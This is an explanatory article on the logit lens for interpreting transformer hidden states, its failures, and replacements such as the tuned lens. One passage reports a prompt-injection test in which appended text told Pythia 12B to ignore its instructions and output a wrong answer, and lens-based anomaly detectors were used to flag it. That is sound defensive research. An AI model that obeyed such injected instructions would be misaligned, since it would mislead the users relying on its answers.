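# Alternatives to the logit lens for reading what language models compute

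## What does the logit lens do, and what would a replacement have to do better?

A language model predicts the next piece of a text through a long series of calculations. Each stage produces a list of numbers that a person can't interpret by looking at it. The logit lens turns such a list into a ranking of words by taking the model's last step, which converts numbers into a prediction, and applying it to the numbers from an intermediate stage. The method takes almost no compute, and since 2020 it has become a standard tool of interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. It also fails in ways that are hard to spot, so researchers have proposed several replacements.

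### From tokens to probabilities

The models covered here are transformers, the design behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current chatbots. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in a table called the embedding. In the largest version of GPT-2, each vector has 1,600 entries. The model passes these vectors, one for each position in the text, through a stack of layers, of which the largest GPT-2 has 48.

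Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). The attention part consists of several heads that run in parallel. For each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the ones before it, collects some information from their vectors in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. Only the heads move information between tokens. The MLP works on each position separately. It expands the vector into more dimensions, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back down. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes attention as mainly routing and combining information across positions, and MLPs as often transforming it or supplying stored facts.

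Neither part overwrites what it receives. Both add to it, and this one design decision makes the logit lens possible. The running total at each position is the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define as the sum of the original embedding and the output of all previous layers. Its value at one layer and one position is a hidden state. If h₀ is the embedding and a_k and m_k are what the attention heads and the MLP of layer k add, the hidden state after layer ℓ is

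h_ℓ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a_ℓ + m_ℓ)

After the last layer, the model turns the total into a prediction. The final normalization rescales this vector to a standard size. The unembedding, a matrix W_U with one row per vocabulary token, then multiplies the rescaled vector to produce one score per token, called the token's logit. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. Training pushes these probabilities towards the token that comes next, so a vector that starts out representing the token at its own position has to end up representing the token at the following position.

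### The lens, and one reading by hand

The logit lens applies those same closing operations to a hidden state h from any layer:

softmax(W_U norm(h))

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) derive the formula above in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. The final hidden state equals h plus everything that the later layers add, and setting those additions to zero gives the formula. A reading is therefore the prediction the model would make if the later layers added nothing to the stream. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes it the same way.

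For example, suppose a toy model has hidden states with two entries and a vocabulary of three tokens, with unembedding rows (2, 0) for "Paris", (1, 1) for "Rome" and (0, 1) for "the". Halfway through the model, the hidden state is (7, 1). RMSNorm, a common form of normalization, divides the state by the root of its mean square, here √((49 + 1)/2) = 5, and gives (1.4, 0.2). Multiplying this by the three rows gives logits of 2.8, 1.6 and 0.2. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 73 percent for "Paris", 22 percent for "Rome" and 5 percent for "the", so the lens reading at this layer is "Paris".

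The remaining layers then add (−6, 6), so the final hidden state is (1, 7). This normalizes to (0.2, 1.4), and the logits become 0.4, 1.6 and 1.4. The model now gives "Rome" 47 percent, "the" 39 percent and "Paris" 14 percent. The earlier reading correctly showed what the model would output if the remaining layers did nothing, but it differs from the actual output because those layers changed the hidden state.

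(Some accounts leave the normalization out of the formula, as Barez and colleagues do. In the toy model this gives midway logits of 14, 8 and 1. The order stays the same but "Paris" rises to 99.8 percent, so the probabilities in a reading deserve less trust than the ranking.)

The older way to inspect hidden states was to train a probe, a small classifier that uses them to predict a property such as sentiment or part of speech. Goswami and Bompilwar (2024) point out in *Lenses* that this requires a separate probe for each layer and a set of labels fixed in advance. The logit lens is more convenient because it needs neither and decodes hidden states with the model's own output head.

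### What it showed in GPT-2

The name comes from the blog post *interpreting GPT*, in which nostalgebraist (2020) ran the lens on the largest GPT-2 as it processed part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract, and printed the top token for each position and layer. (A commenter later noted that a paper on BERT, an earlier Google model, had used essentially the same technique a few months before.) Very early layers often gave nonsense. Somewhat later layers gave shallow guesses, words of the right part of speech or register. By the middle layers, the token the model would finally choose was usually already near the top of the ranking, and the later layers sorted out the order and the probabilities.

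The wrong guesses were often sensible. After "model with 175", the readings included "million" and ended on a comma, while the true continuation was "billion". After "aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", which makes "autoreceptor", and later layers replaced it with the correct "oregressive".

GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so a reading taken before the first layer returns the input token. A surprising result in *interpreting GPT* was that this token vanished from the top of the ranking after a single layer, rather than fading gradually as the prediction formed. Measured by KL divergence, which compares probability distributions, the reading after that layer was already closer to the final output than to the input. *interpreting GPT* speculated that the model converts its input into predictions immediately and uses the remaining layers to refine them.

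That conclusion needed softening almost immediately. A reader objected that KL divergence is not a distance, so a "jump" in it means less than it seems to. The author then plotted the input token's rank at each layer. The token fell quickly, but often only into the hundreds or thousands, which is still high in a vocabulary of 50,257, and three commas in the same passage fell by different amounts. Another commenter found the jump unsurprising because the embedding has only one token to predict from, and the first layer brings in all the context. The pattern is also not general, since Belrose and colleagues found that in two later models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top reading is often the input token in more than half the layers.

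The most instructive case is a prompt that used the phrase "when people say plasma" and then repeated it without the last word. GPT-2 predicted "plasma", but in the lens's readings at that position the word ranked low until the very last layers. The model must have had the word available somewhere, since the context would not otherwise suggest it so strongly. At the first occurrence of "plasma", the readings preserved the input token unusually well. Elhage and colleagues later described a mechanism in small transformers that would fit this. Their "induction heads" find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it, so a word can stay at its old position until a head copies it.

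### Why it works at all

A middle layer need not store information in a form that the unembedding can decode. *interpreting GPT* describes a hypothetical model that performs the same computation as GPT-2, except that each layer first rotates its vector. The rotation loses no information, but the lens's output is meaningless. In the toy model, a quarter turn takes (7, 1) to (−1, 7), which changes the top reading from "Paris" to "the", even though later layers could undo the turn exactly.

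Two features of transformers work against such rotations. First, each layer adds a vector to the state. To turn (7, 1) into (−1, 7), a layer would have to add (−8, 6), which is longer than the state itself, whereas it can leave the state unchanged by adding nothing. Second, weight decay penalises the squares of the model's weights during training. One weight of size 1 incurs a penalty of 1, but four weights of size ¼ that add up to the same effect incur a total penalty of only ¼, so training favours many small changes over a few large ones. Together, these features tend to keep the same content in the same directions from one layer to the next.

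*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) explicitly states the assumption behind the logit lens, that representations use the same coordinates in all layers. This is only a tendency, and the lens depends on it entirely. The lens becomes less reliable when directions change between one layer and the next. Rotating the whole stream at once would do no harm, because the unembedding would rotate too. Elhage and colleagues observe that such a rotation, if also applied to every matrix that touches the stream, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

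nostalgebraist attached a caveat to the method that later users have not always kept in mind, which is that it shows some of what is going on and not all of it. There is a structural reason to believe this. Elhage and colleagues found that embeddings and unembeddings mostly interact with a fairly small fraction of the stream's dimensions, at least in large models, which leaves the rest free for layers to pass information to one another. Whatever a layer stores there barely moves any logit, and the lens reports only logits.

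### Decodable information and used information

Conversely, a lens can show something the model does not use. Information that a layer adds to the residual stream stays there until a later layer removes it, so a hidden state can contain results of earlier processing that no later layer uses. A probe will find them, and a lens may too. Barez and colleagues therefore class lens readings as correlational. A decoded token shows at most that someone can recover the information from the state, not that the model computes with it.

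To get from "decodable" to "used", a researcher has to interfere with the computation and watch the output. Ablation removes something. It may be a whole component, whose output the researcher replaces with zero or with its average, or it may be a single direction w in a hidden state h, in which case the state becomes

h − ((h · w) / (w · w)) w

For example, removing the "Paris" direction (2, 0) from (7, 1) leaves (0, 1). Activation patching instead replaces an internal value with one from another run. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", inserts an internal value from the second run at the same place in the first, and lets the rest of the model continue. The effect is the difference in some score, such as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", between the untouched run and the patched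 one. If the answer changes to "Rome", the inserted value contained the information that distinguishes the two prompts, and the later layers used it.

Both tests provide stronger evidence when they find an effect than when they don't. A large effect is good evidence that the model uses what the researcher changed, though some components support so much of the model's behaviour that removing them reveals little about any one task. Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged behaviour after a removal does not establish that the information was unused. Models often hold the same information in several places, or can reach the same answer by another route.

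### Three jobs for one tool

People use the logit lens for three different purposes, and much of the disagreement over what should replace it comes from failing to distinguish them.

One use of the logit lens is to anticipate the model's output, by showing how early the eventual prediction takes shape and how it changes with depth. Belrose and colleagues treat each layer as an incremental update to a latent prediction of the next token. The final output provides a clear standard for comparison, so a better lens for this purpose would give readings closer to that output, at earlier layers and with less noise.

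Lenses can also be used to reveal intermediate concepts, and much current work uses them this way. Asked for the main language of the country where Mozart was born, a model may work out "Austria" on the way to "German", though "Austria" appears in neither the question nor the answer. *MicroLens* (2026) notes that researchers have used lens readings to argue that multilingual models pass through English and that models resolve multi-step questions internally. According to *What do your logits know?*, such readings can also contain facts that a model has been instructed not to reveal. Matching the final output is the wrong test for this use, because a lens that matched it perfectly at every layer would show "German" throughout and never "Austria". Gurnee and colleagues describe the words they look for as neither echoes of the input nor predictions of the next token. In one of their examples,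 Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 counts to five, and a modified lens shows "halfway" and "done" along the way. Nobody has a list of the correct intermediate concepts to check such readings against, so the evidence has to come from interventions like those above.

The last job is finding which heads and MLPs are responsible for an output. Since the hidden state is a sum, one can apply the unembedding to a single term instead of the total. This technique is called direct logit attribution, and *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) presents it as an extension of the logit lens. A good replacement would have to agree with what happens when the component is removed. Matching the final prediction or producing a readable list of concepts does not help with this job.

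Neel Nanda, a co-author of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, listed fixing direct logit attribution as an open problem for the field. His test case was the smallest GPT-Neo, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. The logit lens seemed to work well on it only if the model's last layer was kept before the unembedding. Nanda asked whether a linear approximation to that layer, taken from its gradients (the rates at which its outputs change as its inputs change), would fix the attribution, and suggested starting with EleutherAI's tuned lens project. He also pointed to failures that a better translation between layers would not fix. A component can matter because it lowers the logits of wrong answers, or because it changes the scale of the final normalization. In the toy model, for example, the later layers add (−6, 6), which leaves the logit of "Rome" unchanged, and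 "Rome" wins because the same addition lowers the logit of "Paris" by 2.4.

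## Where does the logit lens mislead?

In the toy model, later layers changed the answer from "Paris" to "Rome", and the lens correctly showed what the answer would have been without them. A reading can also differ from the output when only the encoding of the answer changed.

### Directions that shift between layers

The logit lens decodes every hidden state as though it came from the final layer, so it can mislead when a direction has a different meaning in an earlier layer. Suppose the unembedding has the row (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog", and the hidden state halfway through the model is (2, 0). RMSNorm rescales this to (1.41, 0), and the lens gives "cat" 80 percent. The later layers then rotate every state by 90 degrees, which takes (2, 0) to (0, 2), so the model outputs "dog" with 80 percent. The direction (1, 0) therefore stands for "dog" at the halfway point, but the lens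 reads it as "cat", its meaning in the final layer.

This kind of error is hard to catch because the lens is sometimes right. A state of (0, 2) reads as "dog", and the same rotation takes it to (−2, 0), where "dog" still wins because "cat" now has a negative logit. A researcher who tested only that state would conclude that the lens works. It also takes many prompts to distinguish a shifted encoding from a real change of answer, because a rotation distorts every state in the same way, while a change of answer depends on the context.

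Belrose and colleagues call the shift representational drift. They measured it in Pythia 12B, an open model from EleutherAI, by comparing the covariance of hidden states (how strongly the dimensions vary, and which vary together) at different layers. The further apart two layers were, the more their covariances differed, and the final layer's often differed sharply from those just before it. They also identified two other sources of error. A few dimensions have extremely high variance at some layers but not others, and these can dominate the lens's output. The layers that the lens skips may also have a nonzero average output, in which case the lens leaves out a constant that the unembedding depends on.

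The best-known failures involve older models, from 2021 and 2022. On GPT-Neo 2.7B, the lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21, even with nostalgebraist's workaround for this family, which keeps the model's last layer before the unembedding. The lens failed differently on BLOOM and OPT 125M, where it gave the input-token readings mentioned earlier, which describe the word already at a position rather than the next one. Grids for two models can therefore look equally tidy even though one shows input words and the other shows predicted words.

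Belrose and colleagues also found that the logit lens is systematically biased towards certain tokens. They averaged the probability that the lens gave each token over a large body of text and compared it with the average in the model's final output, so that random errors would cancel out. In GPT-Neo 2.7B the gap was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, which means that the lens typically gave the tokens most likely in the final output only a sixteenth to a thirty-second of their average probability there. The same measure gave a difference of only 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, which have 160 million and 12 billion parameters. Because of this bias, a word may climb the ranking on every text simply because the lens gives it too little probability in early layers, so its rise doesn't necessarily show that the model is gathering evidence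 for it. They developed the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer, to address both drift and bias.

### Noise in the early layers

In newer models, the logit lens often gives readable output at the middle layers, but the early layers remain a problem. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) applied the lens to Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Over the first half of the layers, the output had an entropy of about 14 bits, which is as uncertain as an even choice among 16,000 tokens. The maximum, with all tokens equally likely, is about 15 bits.

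It would be easy to infer that the model hasn't worked anything out yet. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested this kind of inference with activation patching on the same format of prompt. One prompt asked Llama-2 7B to translate "book" from German into Italian, and another asked it to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the hidden state at the last token of the "book" prompt into the "lemon" prompt, at one layer at a time:

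- At layers 0 to 11, the copy made no difference, and the model gave the Chinese word for lemon.
- At layers 12 to 16, the model gave "limone", the Italian word for lemon.
- At layers 17 to 31, it gave "libro", the Italian word for book.

The state already determined the output language from layer 12, where the lens's output was still close to uniform. But some early layers do lack the relevant content. Dumas and colleagues found only information about the prompt's format at that position before layer 11, and nothing about the translation task. The lens gives noise in both cases, so a noisy output is only weak evidence that a layer lacks the content.

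A common remedy is to ignore low probabilities. For example, *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) applies a threshold of 10 percent to reduce false matches. But the study's formula leaves out the final normalization. In the "Paris" and "Rome" example, that omission alone would lower "Rome" from 22 percent to 0.2 percent, well below the threshold.

### Concepts without a token of their own

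A lens can only return tokens from the vocabulary, and many concepts have no single token. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) report in *PatchLens* that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. They built a browser tool that lets non-experts use the logit lens and activation patching, and found that the lens works best when the continuation is a single predictable token.

Researchers often avoid words that are split into several tokens. Wendler and colleagues searched Llama-2's vocabulary for Chinese words that were single tokens and had single-token English translations, and found 139. Of the words they used in other languages, only 55 percent of the French, 43 percent of the German and 13 percent of the Russian were single tokens. This choice may have affected the results. When the model only had to repeat a word, English readings came first in most languages, but in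 Chinese the probability of the correct token rose at the same time as that of the English one, or faster. Wendler and colleagues suggest that a word with its own token might skip the English stage.

Logit lens readings are even harder to interpret for some writing systems. Llama-3's tokenizer splits Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, into single bytes, so the lens shows fragments. For this reason, *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) uses the older Llama-2-13B for its illustrations.

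Synonyms cause a different problem, because they divide a concept's probability among several tokens. Dumas and colleagues note that "commerce", "magasin" and "boutique" can all translate "shop" into French. Suppose each has a logit of 3, and an unrelated word has 3.5. If these are the only candidates, the three words for "shop" together have 65 percent of the probability, but the unrelated word ranks first with 35 percent. Dumas and colleagues therefore added up the probabilities of all the translations they could find in a multilingual dictionary.

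The lens can also mislead when one token covers several concepts. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-2B the text "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a". The lens scored "bug" 20 logits above "insect", as one would hope. But the unembedding has a single row for all senses of "bug", so the reading would look the same whether the state represented a software fault or a beetle. Here the prompt and the comparison with "insect" make clear that it represents a software fault, though a researcher searching for unexpected concepts would have neither.

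### Readable but unused, used but unreadable

Even a clear word, read in the right sense, may play no part in the computation. In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues held with thirteen philosophy graduate students, one student used the lens to look for gender stereotypes in Llama-3.1-8B. The student's prompt listed "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress" and ended with "pilot:". The lens ranked "steward" highly at several layers, but the model's output was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". "Steward" might be a trace of a stereotype that later layers suppressed, or a by-product that no later layer used. The lens can't distinguish these possibilities, so the student was reasonably "not sure" what to conclude.

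The top word can also be a poor guide to how a state will affect the model's output. In a demonstration of the PatchLens tool, the top reading for the layer 20 state at "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower is "France", and "Paris" is third. Copying this state into the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris". The state contained what the model needed to produce "Paris", but the top reading alone didn't show this.

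The logit lens's token ranking doesn't show content in directions that barely change any logit, so a confident reading can come from a small part of the hidden state. Wendler and colleagues estimated how much this matters in Llama-2 70B, which has 80 layers, by measuring how closely the hidden state aligned with the token vectors. On their scale, 100 percent is the typical alignment of token vectors with one another. The figure stayed around 20 percent until layer 70 and then rose to about 30. In layers 41 to 70, it was that low even though the lens's output was sharply concentrated, with an entropy of only 1 to 2 bits.

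Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, report an especially clear case of information that is present in a model's state but has little effect there. They studied Google's 34-layer Gemma-3-4b, using learned features rather than the lens. At layers 24 and 25, fifty features captured 91 to 95 percent of the average difference between states for closely related target languages, such as Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish. Yet when they copied the last token's state from one translation run into the other, the output switched language in 6 to 7 percent of cases, compared with 0 to 3 percent without copying. With English as the new target, the same copying at layer 24 succeeded in 76 to 97 percent of cases. They caution that the choice between the related languages may depend on other token positions, which they didn't alter.

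### Does Llama-2 think in English?

The longest-running dispute about lens readings began with a translation task. Wendler and colleagues showed Llama-2 four French words with their Chinese translations and then the word "fleur". The model correctly produced the Chinese word, 花, but the top reading in the middle layers was the English word "flower". They found the same pattern when the model had to fill in a missing word, and in all three sizes of the model. In the largest, no language stood out up to layer 40, English dominated from layer 41 to 70, and Chinese dominated from layer 71 on. Almost 90 percent of Llama-2's training text is English, and 0.13 percent is Chinese.

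Wendler and colleagues argue that the middle layers represent concepts that belong to no particular language, and that English words score highest under the logit lens because their vectors happen to lie closest to those concepts. They didn't accept the alternative explanation that the model translates a problem into English, solves it and translates the answer back.

A simplified version of their sketch shows how this could work. Let the first entry of the state represent the concept of a flower and the second the language, with negative values for English and positive ones for Chinese. The unembedding rows are (2, −1) for "flower" and (1, 1) for 花. A state of (3, 0) contains the concept but nothing specific to either language, yet it normalizes to (1.41, 0), and the lens gives the English word "flower" a probability of 80 percent. Later layers add (0, 3) to select Chinese. The resulting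 state, (3, 3), normalizes to (1, 1), and the model outputs 花 with a probability of 73 percent.

The readings do support a weaker claim, that the middle-layer representations of a model trained mostly on English are closer to English words than to their equivalents in other languages. This could matter if, for instance, English associations influence answers in Chinese. But the readings don't establish that the model forms English words or needs them to reach the answer.

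Patching provides better evidence on that point. Dumas and colleagues, some of whom worked on the original study, averaged the hidden states for the same concept from prompts in five different input languages, none of them English. Inserting this average raised the probability of the correct Chinese translation above what a single source prompt achieved. If each state were tied to its own language, averaging should have garbled the concept. They saw the same improvement in five other models, including Llama-3 8B and Aya 23 8B, the latter trained specifically to be multilingual. This suggests that concept and language are separable, at least for simple nouns in a translation task.

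Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They had four models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and counted how often the English equivalent of a word appeared in the lens readings. For Mandarin, the share ranged from 41 percent of words in Aya-23-35B to 71 percent in Gemma-2-27b. English equivalents often appeared for nouns and verbs, but in Aya and Llama they rarely appeared for words such as "the" and "of". These counts have the same weakness as the earlier readings, since a language-neutral concept would also produce them.

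Schut and colleagues' second experiment is harder to dismiss. They built steering vectors from sentences in different languages. Adding such a vector to a model's hidden states pushes the model towards a topic. Vectors from English sentences generally worked better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. Schut and colleagues argue that the source language shouldn't matter if the concept space is truly universal. This is a good argument against a language-neutral space, but a weaker one against Wendler and colleagues' version, in which the concepts lean towards English. A model trained on far more English text than text in other languages might also form cleaner representations of English sentences, which would yield better vectors.

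Qian and Scherrer's experiments distinguish the choice of output language from the content of the translation, which the earlier debate did not. They took passages that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the last token's state from the good run into the bad one. When the good run was a translation into English, the copy began switching the output to English at layers 15 to 16 of Gemma-3-4b. A state from an unrelated passage switched the language just as well. The state from the matching passage started to improve the content only at layer 17. Switches to other target languages, such as Chinese and Hindi, mostly began at layers 22 to 24. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same order at different depths, though less sharply in Llama. Because the English signal works without the right content, it looks more like a default choice of output language than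 an English translation of the passage. The order may depend on the task, however. Dumas and colleagues also found that language came before concept, but they mention parallel work on factual recall that found the reverse.

The language of a lens's output can also mislead. He et al. studied lenses that, unlike the plain logit lens, learn a translation between layers from sample text. They fitted one on English text and another on Chinese, then applied both to the same hidden states of Ministral-3-8B. At one layer, the two lenses disagreed on the top token for every prompt, whereas lenses fitted on different samples of the same language disagreed on at most 10 percent. The plain logit lens isn't fitted on sample text, but it uses the model's unembedding, which comes from the same English-heavy training as the rest of the model. The computation may still be biased toward English, but English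 words in a lens's output are poor evidence of that without an intervention.

### Latin letters without English

Gurgurov and colleagues studied writing systems by asking models to transliterate words, that is, to write them in another script. When Llama-2-13B converted the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, the readings between layers 20 and 40 included "ka", "adu" and "va", which are pieces of "kaduva", the Malayalam word in Latin letters. Neither the input nor the output used the Latin alphabet, and the intermediate word was Malayalam, not English. They found such romanized pieces in the upper layers of five models, for target scripts including Arabic, Telugu, Cyrillic and Greek.

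They then looked beyond the lens and identified five attention heads in the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B that control the choice of script. When they replaced these heads' outputs with those from a run in Devanagari, the model switched from Latin letters to Devanagari on all 70 test prompts, provided they made the replacement at every generated token. Replacing the outputs of five random heads had no effect. When they silenced the ten strongest heads on prompts in native script, 20 percent of the answers came out in Latin letters, but silencing them never caused a switch in the other direction.

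Gurgurov and colleagues conclude that Latin script is a "privileged substrate" for how models represent written language. The interventions support part of this conclusion: Latin script acts as a fallback when the model selects a script for its output. They don't test whether transliteration depends on the romanized stage. Testing that would require removing "kaduva" from the middle layers and checking whether the model could still write the word in Devanagari. The claim that models pass through Latin letters when converting between scripts therefore still depends on the lens.

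### A tool that didn't transfer

Some methods use the logit lens to change a model's output, and they can fail on models where their assumptions don't hold. Chuang and colleagues introduced DoLa to make models more factual. It assumes that facts emerge gradually in the later layers and may not overtake a plausible mistake by the final one. DoLa picks the earlier candidate layer whose lens reading differs most from the final prediction, then favours the tokens whose probability has grown by the largest factor since that layer. For example, if a wrong answer goes from 20 to 40 percent and the right one from 3 to 30, DoLa chooses the right one because its probability has grown tenfold while the other's has only doubled.

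The original tests used only first-generation Llama models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) repeated them on ten models from seven families. It used TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, and FACTOR, which tests whether it prefers a factual continuation of a news text. The figures below give the percentage of probability on true answers for TruthfulQA and the percentage accuracy for FACTOR, with the best settings the researchers found for each model.

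| Model | TruthfulQA, normal | TruthfulQA, DoLa | FACTOR, normal | FACTOR, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 41 | 52 | 58 | 63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 43 | 44 | 72 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 49 | 49 | 76 | 76 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 37 | 52 | 51 | 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 48 | 48 | 76 | 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 40 | 40 | 67 | 67 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 58 | 51 | 69 | 68 |
| Llama 2 70B | 54 | 54 | 83 | 82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 56 | 56 | 85 | 86 |
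| Qwen 2 72B | 63 | 46 | 82 | 82 |

Only the original Llama improved clearly on both tests. Even its gain on TruthfulQA was smaller than the one Chuang and colleagues had reported, which took the figure to 64 percent. They hadn't converted DoLa's scores into proper probabilities, so the length of an answer could affect the result.

Da Silva and colleagues traced the failure to the assumption that facts emerge gradually. When they followed the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers through the layers, both stayed low and then rose sharply at the same layer, so earlier readings don't help to tell them apart. They also tested two methods based on patching on up to 36 models and found that the performance of these methods also varied widely.

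### How 2026 papers qualify their readings

Recent papers often state the limits of the lens. Gurgurov and colleagues use only the last ten layers, where the romanized pieces are legible, and describe their readings as a "decodability signal rather than direct causal evidence". Qian and Scherrer put their lens results in an appendix, as a check on what they had already found by patching.

*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) compares three reasoning models and warns that evidence from the logit lens is suggestive rather than causal. Yet it takes the appearance of Japanese tokens in early layers to suggest that reasoning in Japanese is more than a surface-level effect. That may be true, but because early-layer readings are so unreliable, the claim would need support from an intervention.

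*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) takes a more useful precaution by checking whether the lens can detect the kind of content it failed to find. In one setting, the lens shows no words about poison or fish in a vector that might have contained traces of a hidden behaviour. In a second vector, which must encode the behaviour because of how the researchers constructed it, the lens shows ten such words among the top hundred at layer 32. The lens can therefore read this content at this layer, which makes the absence of such words from the first vector much more informative. It would still miss the behaviour if the model encoded it in directions that the unembedding doesn't read.

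## Does training a translator for each layer fix the problem?

The tuned lens uses the same unembedding as the logit lens, but first applies a separate learned correction for each layer, which converts the hidden state into the form the final layer produces. It has much less token bias than the logit lens and predicts the model's output much better. But because it is trained only to predict that output, it is poor at showing the steps that lead to it.

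### How the tuned lens works

Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens in two steps. The first step adds a learned vector b_ℓ, which is the same for every text and stands in for the average output of the layers that the logit lens skips. The second step multiplies the hidden state by a learned matrix A_ℓ, which can rotate and stretch it to undo representational drift. The matrix and the vector together make up the layer's translator, and the lens is

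softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

In the "cat" and "dog" example, the later layers rotate every state by 90 degrees, so the right translator is that same rotation with b_ℓ = 0. It takes the halfway state (2, 0) to (0, 2), and the lens then gives "dog" 80 percent, as the model does.

To train the translators, one runs the model on ordinary text, without changing its weights, and adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ until the readings match the final output as closely as possible. KL divergence measures the mismatch. If the model gives token v a probability of p(v) and the lens gives it q(v), then

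KL = Σ p(v) log₂(p(v) / q(v))

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. In the "Paris" and "Rome" example, the logit lens gave the three tokens 73, 22 and 5 percent halfway through, while the final output was 14, 47 and 39 percent. This is a divergence of 1.3 bits, and a perfect match would score 0. The target is the model's own output rather than the token that actually follows in the text. Belrose and colleagues chose it so that a translator has no incentive to learn things that the model hasn't learned, which is a known problem with probes.

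Training the translators takes little compute. A full set took under an hour on a machine with eight A40 GPUs. Training ran for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens, taken where possible from the validation set of the model's own pretraining data. Each translator starts as the identity (A_ℓ changes nothing and b_ℓ is zero), so the tuned lens begins as the logit lens and changes only as training improves it. Reusing the model's unembedding also saves memory. In the largest GPT-2, A_ℓ has 2.6 million entries per layer, whereas a separate unembedding for each layer would have 80 million.

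### Results from 2023

Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters, all now several generations old. They compared perplexity, which expresses a prediction's uncertainty as a number of equally likely tokens. In the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity curves varied less between models. It also gave plausible predictions in the early layers of GPT-Neo 2.7B, where the logit lens had failed. In BLOOM 560M, it did better both with and without the workaround of keeping the model's last layer, so the two fixes are complementary.

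Translators trained on one layer usually worked on nearby layers with only a modest loss. In Pythia 12B, the loss was larger when the two layers' covariances were less alike (a rank correlation of −0.78 between loss and similarity), which supports the view that the translators correct for drift. Translators trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chatbot fine-tuned from it. Their readings were at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than those of translators trained on Vicuna itself, and the difference wasn't significant on chat conversations.

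A lens could still predict the output from features that the model doesn't use. To check this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the direction whose removal changed the tuned lens's output most, then the next most important direction at right angles to it, and so on. They removed the same directions from the model's hidden states, by setting the value along each to its average, and measured the effect on the model's output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. A second test, on Pythia 160M, replaced the values along the ten most important directions with those from another text. The tuned lens's output changed in ways more similar to the model's than the logit lens's output did, though the advantage was modest.

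They also used the tuned lens to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a model's input. They gave Pythia 12B questions from nine multiple-choice tests, some followed by a message telling it to ignore its instructions and print a particular wrong answer. They trained a standard outlier detector, using only normal prompts, on how the probabilities of the possible answers changed from layer to layer. Each score below is the chance that the detector rated an attacked prompt as more unusual than a normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column gives the scores for a baseline that uses no lens and measures how far a middle-layer hidden state is from normal ones.

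| Test | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Hidden-state distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| MC TACO | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| MNLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QNLI | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| QQP | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

The tuned lens did much better than the logit lens, although a second detector narrowed the gap (on BoolQ, for example, the logit lens rose to 0.89). But the baseline did as well as the tuned lens or better on every test except ARC-Challenge, where the logit lens nearly matched the tuned lens. The experiment shows that a crude attack on a 2023 model leaves clear traces in its hidden states, and that these traces can be found without a lens.

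### Linear shortcuts and later tokens

Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, developed a method similar to the tuned lens at the same time. They used linear regression to find the matrix that best predicts a later layer's hidden state from an earlier layer's. The regression minimises the squared distance between states, which counts every dimension, whereas the tuned lens's loss counts only differences that affect the prediction. The method works between any two layers and needs little data. For the 48-layer GPT-2, they used one position from each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences. Up to layer 44, their method's top token matched the model's final choice over 20 percentage points more often than the logit lens's did.

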